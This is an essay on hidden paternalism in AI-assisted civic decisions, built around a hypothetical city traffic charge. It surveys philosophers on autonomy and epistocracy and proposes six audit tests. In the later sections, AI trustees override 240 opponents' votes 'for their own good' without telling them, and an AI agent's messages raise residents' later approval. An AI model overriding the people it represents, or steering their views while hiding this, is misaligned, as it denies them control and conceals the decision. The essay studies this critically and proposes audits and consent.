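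To save residents' time, the city could have its AI cast one provisional vote as a delegate and another as a long-term trustee, and consult the resident only when the two differ. Some residents would have to check much more often than others. In the simulation, the two roles produced different votes on contested policies in at least 43 per cent of cases for Republican profiles, but possibly in as few as 6 per cent for Democratic profiles.

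## Telling error correction from hidden paternalism

A city that lets an AI vote as a trustee knows it is overriding some residents. Officials can also override residents without a trustee, by changing a number in the software that processes the monthly survey. Suppose they do this to keep the traffic charge in month 4 because they think residents would regret losing it, but tell the public that they adjusted the figures for noise. This is hidden paternalism, and to outsiders it looks the same as an honest correction for survey error.

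### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines paternalism as interfering with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, only because one believes it will improve their welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good. An interference can be paternalistic even if the person doesn't object. Someone who doesn't know about an interference hasn't consented to it, and few residents will ever hear of a smoothing weight.

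The interference condition is the hardest to apply here, because a city that gives an answer less weight doesn't force anyone to do anything. *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* (Hausman, 2018) defines a policy as paternalist if it aims, for a person's benefit, to replace a judgement that properly belongs to that person with the policy-maker's. This definition doesn't require coercion. Residents are entitled to their own opinion of the charge, so replacing it for their own good would count as paternalist.

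Dworkin also separates soft from hard paternalism, using John Stuart Mill's example of someone about to cross a damaged bridge. A soft paternalist would stop them only long enough to find out whether they know about the damage. A hard paternalist might also stop someone who knows and wants to cross anyway. A fixed two-month wait after a frightening accident resembles soft paternalism. If residents still oppose the charge once they have had time to learn the facts, a soft paternalist has no reason to delay further.

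Begon warns in *Recent Work on: Paternalism* that even soft paternalism requires someone to decide how competent a choice must be before others should respect it, and that this decision can be a pretext for distrusting certain groups. A city that imposed a cooling-off period only when drivers changed their minds would deserve to be suspected of using such a pretext.

Several people usually take such a decision, and their reasons may differ. A statistician may want heavy smoothing because she expects large survey errors, a transport official because he thinks residents will be grateful later, and a councillor because refunds are expensive. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, discusses this difficulty and considers calling particular reasons for an action paternalistic instead of the action as a whole. In this case, only the transport official's reason would be paternalistic.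 Hausman mentions another possible test, whether officials would have adopted the policy if they had no other reasons for it. If they would still want heavy smoothing with a perfectly accurate survey and no cost of changing policy, they have an unstated motive.

### How a technical choice can hide it

Survey error justified a smoothing weight of λ = 0.46, which puts estimated support in month 4 at 49.0 per cent, so the city suspends the charge. If an official instead picks λ = 0.2 because residents "will come round", the estimate is 51.7 per cent and the charge stays. The official has overridden the residents, but anyone reading the record will see only a choice of smoothing weight.

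Filtering out uninformed answers gives officials even more room to influence the result. Suppose the city asks its 1,000 respondents five factual questions about the charge and drops everyone who gets fewer than three right. In month 4, 430 of the 1,000 support the charge. If 300 people fail the quiz, including 80 supporters, 350 of the remaining 700 support the charge. That is the 50 per cent needed to keep it. If the pass mark were two, perhaps only 100 would fail, including 30 supporters. Support would then be 400 out of 900, or 44 per cent, and the city would suspend the charge.

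The decision can be hardest to see when it is inside a model's estimate of welfare. A language model might score a resident's welfare at 80 if the charge is kept and 50 if it is suspended. Nobody has measured the resident's welfare, and the scores may largely reflect the model's default positions, even though they look like measurements.

Technical language also changes what people argue about. *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review* (Waldron, 2006) makes a similar complaint about American judges. The Supreme Court's opinion in *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion case, is about fifty pages long but has only a couple of paragraphs on the moral importance of reproductive rights. When the House of Commons debated a bill to liberalise abortion in 1966, members spent about a hundred pages of the official record on the moral and practical questions. Waldron thinks judges worry about whether they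 are entitled to decide, and so write mainly about texts and precedents. He concedes that legislatures can also debate badly. Officials who have to defend λ = 0.2 may likewise talk about variances instead of the speeding on side streets.

### Objections to overriding people who are wrong

Several philosophers argue that the city wouldn't be entitled to overrule drivers even if the officials were right that the charge would make them better off.

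Waldron starts with a citizen who has heard the arguments for a decision and still disagrees with it. She can ask why other people got to decide and she didn't, and why the views of those who agreed with her didn't count for more. Majority voting offers a reasonable answer to the second question, because it is neutral between the outcomes and gives each opinion the greatest weight possible if all are weighted equally. A random survey can also offer a fairly good answer to the first, since every resident had the same chance of being selected.

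A quiz filter can't be justified this way to the 300 people it removes. Smoothing is a harder case. It treats all of this month's respondents alike, but if people have changed their minds, their old answers now count against their new ones, while people who haven't changed lose nothing. The disadvantage is temporary and affects both sides, so a resident might accept it to avoid mistakes. It is harder to justify when the smoothing is heavier than the mistakes require.

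Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, adds that people must be able to see that they are being treated as equals. Christiano argues that people have a fundamental interest in having their judgement respected when they disagree about justice and the common good, and that robustly democratic decisions satisfy this interest publicly. By this standard, a secret adjustment wrongs residents even if it is fair, because a driver who sees only the adjusted figure can't tell whether the city counted drivers equally.

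Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts that some people know better than others what should be done, but calls it the expert/boss fallacy to conclude that this gives them authority. He asks the expert, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know best, but gets the right to operate mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so political authority needs some other basis. Estlund argues that any justification for that authority must be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people may doubt that the supposed experts are experts.

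Estlund doesn't think fairness is enough, however. Tossing a coin would give everybody an equal chance and cost far less than an election, yet nobody would accept laws made that way. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, because the procedure is reasonably good at finding the truth and people can agree that it is. This standard allows errors to be corrected. Supporters and opponents of the charge could both agree in January that the city should allow for sampling error, since neither side knows whom the correction will help, but they could hardly agree that officials should decide which side is thinking clearly.

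The economist Robert Sugden, a critic of preference purification, objects that economists often write as if they were advising a benevolent planner who will choose the best outcome for everyone. He would instead address citizens and show them arrangements that each of them could see as serving their own interests. On this view, an analyst who thinks drivers misunderstand the charge should explain it to them. This is good advice, but the city still needs a way to decide what to do if drivers hear the explanation and remain opposed.

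### The case for overriding people

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly argues that governments would often advance people's own goals more effectively by preventing them from acting on their decisions. She defends coercion as well as nudges. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she relies on research into defects in human reasoning, which she thinks people can't correct by taking more care. Reidy (2016), in *Reading Room*, reports that she has defended New York's ban on sodas over 16 ounces and believes that intervention is worthwhile when "the costs are small and the benefit is large".

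This is a serious reply to the argument from equal standing. If everybody reasons badly some of the time, a law that protects everybody from the same mistake doesn't treat anyone as inferior. The reply works best for goals that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding lung cancer. It works less well for the traffic charge, because residents disagree about how much money cleaner air is worth. A soda ban is also a public law that people can read, criticise and vote to repeal. Conly's argument could therefore support an openly paternalist charge, but not one that an official falsely presents as a statistical correction.

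Hausman's account of when policy-makers can know better has similar limits. He thinks they rely on what he calls a folk theory of well-being, a list of rough truths like "health is generally good" and "pain is generally bad". They can use it to conclude that people eat too much cake on average, but not that a man who has just lost his job shouldn't have a slice today. This counts against a trustee that claims to score each resident's welfare to the nearest point. But Hausman also observes that outsiders can be confident that someone in a rage or panic is likely to choose less wisely, even if they don't know what the right choice would be. That would justify a short delay after the accident in month 4, without the city having to decide whether the charge is good for residents.

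The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy, a system that gives more political power to people who know more. Brennan (2016) describes one form of it, a "simulated oracle". Every citizen votes, states their policy preferences, takes a test of basic political knowledge and gives their demographic details. A statistician then calculates what a public with the same demographics would want if it were better informed. The proposal uses Bartels's method for studying elections as a way to govern, and it has the same weakness, since informed people may differ from others in more than knowledge.

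*Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet* quotes Brennan's answer to Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to think that expertise is enough to justify power over others. Brennan replies that an epistocrat can avoid the fallacy by claiming only that ignorant and irrational voters have no right to impose their decisions on everybody else, just as a defendant shouldn't have to accept the verdict of an incompetent jury. This argument isn't paternalist, because it aims to protect people from other people's votes. A city that used this argument to defend a quiz filter would have to show that the answers it dropped were harming others, and couldn't appeal to the interests of the people who gave them.

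The city would also need a reliable way to identify incompetence, and *Finding the Epistocrats* argues that there isn't one. Estlund points out that parents do badly on pollsters' questions about important matters in raising healthy and educated children, yet few people would conclude that they can't make good decisions for their children. Scores on tests of political knowledge also differ by sex and ethnic group, so a filter based on them would silence some groups more than others.

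The philosopher Ahlstrom-Vij proposes "modelled democracy", which passes everyone's votes through a statistical model of informed preferences, and denies that this is epistocracy. Unlike a quiz filter, it keeps universal suffrage. But when a driver votes against the charge, the model may count people like her as supporters. The city would then be attributing to her side an opinion that it rejected, even though her vote was included in the calculation.

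### Protecting other people

Many good reasons for refusing to follow a majority have nothing to do with paternalism. If the city keeps the charge because suspending it would put 50 residents with severe asthma in hospital, it interferes with drivers for the sake of other people, so Dworkin's third condition isn't met. The same holds if the city keeps the charge for the sake of people who will live there in thirty years. They can't answer surveys today, so a system that follows only surveys gives their interests weight only to the extent that present residents care about them.

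One decision can be paternalistic towards some people and not others, as Grill argues. Officials might keep the charge partly to protect residents with asthma and partly because drivers would benefit from more walking. Only the second reason is paternalistic, and the city should be able to defend the decision without it.

Christiano holds that a democratic decision loses its authority when it clearly violates core democratic or liberal rights. Even a small violation is enough, such as barring one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. Christiano treats whether a court should then step in as mainly a question of fact. A court should do so if it reliably strikes down laws that violate these rights and reliably leaves other laws alone. An AI system with the power to block majority decisions would have to meet both conditions. A system that caught every threat to a minority but also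 blocked half of the ordinary decisions that drivers won would fail.

Officials can also misuse this argument by exaggerating the harm to others. They should therefore name the people they are protecting, estimate the harm, and say what evidence would change their minds.

### Preferences that the policy has shaped

Residents' later approval may not settle the matter, though officials may expect it to. The political theorist Johannes Kniess explains why in responding to Thaler and Sunstein, who defend nudges partly by arguing that influence is unavoidable. A cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, they argue, so it may as well be the salad. Kniess replies that this argument proves more than they want. The layout affects only what people take on a single day, but if it is permanent, it may in time change what they like. People treat default options as advice, come to enjoy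 things they try, and grow to like whatever they see often.

Thaler and Sunstein want to help people achieve their own goals without choosing the goals for them. Kniess presents them with a dilemma. If a government may steer people's choices because it can't avoid influencing them, by the same reasoning it may steer their goals. But then it can't defend its policy by appealing to those goals, because it helped create them. If unavoidable influence doesn't justify steering goals, it doesn't justify steering choices either, and nudges need a different defence.

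Kniess's own proposal uses what the philosopher John Rawls called primary goods, such as health and wealth, which are useful to people whatever else they want. When preferences are easily shaped, a government should encourage those that increase people's share of primary goods. When they are firm, it should follow them as long as they are compatible with fair institutions and following them won't lead to future preferences that reduce that share. For instance, it shouldn't nudge people towards an unhealthy diet merely because their culture has taught them to want one.

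When primary goods conflict, Kniess leaves the choice to democratic discussion. The traffic charge sets health against money, so under his theory the decision goes back to the residents. Kniess accepts that this looks circular, because citizens whose preferences the government has shaped then decide how it should shape them. He answers that open discussion can change those preferences too, but that is reassuring only if the city doesn't control the discussion.

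### Six tests for a discount

An auditor can ask the same six questions about a smoothing weight, a filter or a trustee's score:

| Question | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Did the city fix the discount before it knew the result? | It published λ in January and left it alone | It lowered λ after seeing the 43 per cent |
| Would the discount apply if opinion swung the other way? | Suspending and restoring the charge both take three majorities in a row | Only majorities against the charge have to wait |
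| Is the discount within what measured error justifies? | The weight follows from the survey's known error | The smoothing is heavier, and survey error is the only stated reason |
| Can people see it and override it cheaply? | The city publishes the raw figure too, and an ordinary council vote can set the discount aside | The city publishes only the adjusted figure |
| Does it expire? | The delay ends on a date announced in month 4 | The delay lasts until officials think that opinion has settled |
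| Do the people it overrode accept it later, without the system having produced their acceptance? | Most approve a year later, including those who had no contact with the system | Only those who received the system's messages approve |

Fixing a discount in advance stops officials from choosing the result they want, but the rule itself could still be biased. The second test checks for this bias. For a smoothing rule, the auditor can replace each month's support figure with 100 minus that figure, start from a city without a charge, and check that every decision reverses. For a quiz, opponents of the charge could write half of the questions. A rule that protects residents with asthma will fail the test because it is meant to favour one outcome, so the city can't call it error correction, though it may be a good rule.

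The third test needs care because officials can always claim that the survey is less accurate than it looks. With a weight of 0.27, which allows for twice the textbook error, the city would have suspended the charge in month 5, when the average reached 49.4 per cent. With λ = 0.2, the city never suspends it. Even the generous estimate of survey error therefore doesn't explain why the charge survived.

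Publishing a discount isn't enough to pass the fourth test, since people may know exactly how a city is overriding them and still have no way to stop it. Their silence doesn't show that they agree, either, because many people, like most Habermolt users, never correct what a system does in their name.

The sixth test is the hardest to run. If support for the charge is back at 52 per cent in month 8, residents have come to accept the charge, but not necessarily the city's decision to ignore them in month 4. The city has to ask the people who were opposed in month 4 about that decision separately. It should also find out what influenced their answers. Suppose an AI agent regularly sends a random half of them messages defending the decision and sends the others nothing. If 70 per cent of the first group approve of the decision a year later, but only 45 per cent of the second, the messages raised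 approval by 25 points. The 45 per cent is the better guide to whether people accept the decision, although it may still include some who have just got used to the charge.

An override can pass all six tests and still be wrong. Waldron and Estlund would object to a paternalist rule even if it were public, symmetrical and temporary. If an override fails the third test, officials are doing something besides correcting errors, and they should say what it is. It may not be paternalism, since they may want to avoid refunds or protect a minority.

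### Deferring to a swing that the operator caused

An official can also abuse deference to public opinion. Someone who wants to abolish the charge could publicise the accident heavily, run the survey that week, and announce that the city must respect the public's wishes. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using AI summaries of public opinion to rationalise political decisions after the fact. They compare a good summary to a compass, which suggests a direction without prescribing a route. A summary can guide decisions this way only if the official using it hasn't skewed the survey behind it.

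An official may be able to get a desired survey result without falsifying anything, just by choosing when to ask. If true support for the charge is 52 per cent, one survey in ten will show support below 50, so an official who runs four surveys has about a 35 per cent chance of getting at least one majority against the charge to act on.

Switching between rules is just as effective. An official who dislikes the charge could defer to public opinion in month 4 and suspend it at once, then require three majorities in a row before restoring it, which would delay its return until month 8. An official who likes the charge could smooth the survey results with λ = 0.2 and never suspend it. Both have the same eight surveys, and each can give a respectable reason for every step.

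The remedies are much the same as for discounts. The city should fix the survey dates, questions and decision rule in advance, and someone other than the operator should run the survey. The operator should keep its campaigns and its AI agent away from a random comparison group. If support is 51 per cent in that group and 43 per cent among everyone else, the operator has lowered support by 8 points, and the charge would have kept majority support without its influence.

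The city shouldn't subtract those 8 points if accurate information produced them, but accurate information can still be one-sided. Kniess discusses fuel-economy labels on new cars, which tell buyers about one feature and leave out speed and design. A city's accident reports would also be accurate but one-sided if it published every accident near the charging zone and none elsewhere. An auditor should therefore check both whether the operator's statements were accurate and what they left out, and ask the comparison group again after giving it a fuller account.

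### Auditing a smoothing rule

Suppose the city announces in January that it will use λ = 0.2 "to remove survey error". It publishes the raw and smoothed figures every month. The council can overrule the result by an ordinary vote, and the rule expires after a year unless the council renews it.

The city fixed the rule before it knew the results, and the rule treats swings in both directions alike. Residents can see the rule and have a way to change it. It also expires, and even before then the old answers lose influence, falling to about a quarter of the average after six months. The city hasn't asked the opponents from month 4 whether it was right to wait, so the rule hasn't yet passed or failed the last test.

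The rule fails the test of measured error because it smooths more than the survey's error justifies. The city can fix this by using the weight that the error does justify and adding a separate cooling-off period. That design would also have kept the charge through the dip, but the city would have had to admit in month 4 that a majority probably opposed the charge and that it had chosen to wait.

### Auditing a trustee

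Now suppose the city gives each resident an AI trustee like those in Fulay and colleagues' simulation. Each trustee scores both options for its resident, giving the short term a weight of 0.2, and then votes on the resident's behalf. The city publishes only the totals. In month 4, 430 of 1,000 residents support the charge and 570 oppose it. The trustees override 240 of the opponents and 10 of the supporters, so the charge wins by 660 votes to 340.

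The designers chose the weight in advance, but the model produces the scores each month, and its supplier can change those scores by updating the model. The system therefore passes the first test only if the city freezes the model and tests it before the survey.

The trustees override 42 per cent of opponents and 2 per cent of supporters. This gap suggests bias but doesn't prove it, because the charge may be good for most people. A fairer test is to give the same model an invented city where the charge raises pollution and costs residents more than it saves them. The trustees are responding to the facts if they override supporters there as readily as they override opponents in the original case, but they are biased towards the charge if they still vote to keep it.

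The city can also ask the opponents again, in plainer words. If 15 per cent of them had misread the question or ticked the wrong box, error accounts for about 86 of the 570 answers. At least 154 of the 240 overrides then need another explanation. The trustees have judged that these residents understood the question and gave the wrong answer, and the city has acted on that judgement for the residents' own good. This is paternalism on Dworkin's definition, and the city would be hiding it by calling it improved preference estimation.

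The system fails the remaining tests as well. Residents don't see how their trustees voted, the arrangement has no end date, and if the trustees also explain the charge, residents' later approval will be partly a result of the trustees' influence.

Consent would do more than any technical repair to remove the paternalism. A resident could instruct an agent to wait 30 days before acting on a change of mind that follows a frightening news story. The agent would then be following the resident's own instruction, so Dworkin's second condition, the absence of consent, would no longer hold. For the instruction to remain the resident's own, they must choose the waiting period and the weight given to the long term, be told whenever the agent holds back a vote, and be able to cancel the arrangement once the 30 days are over.
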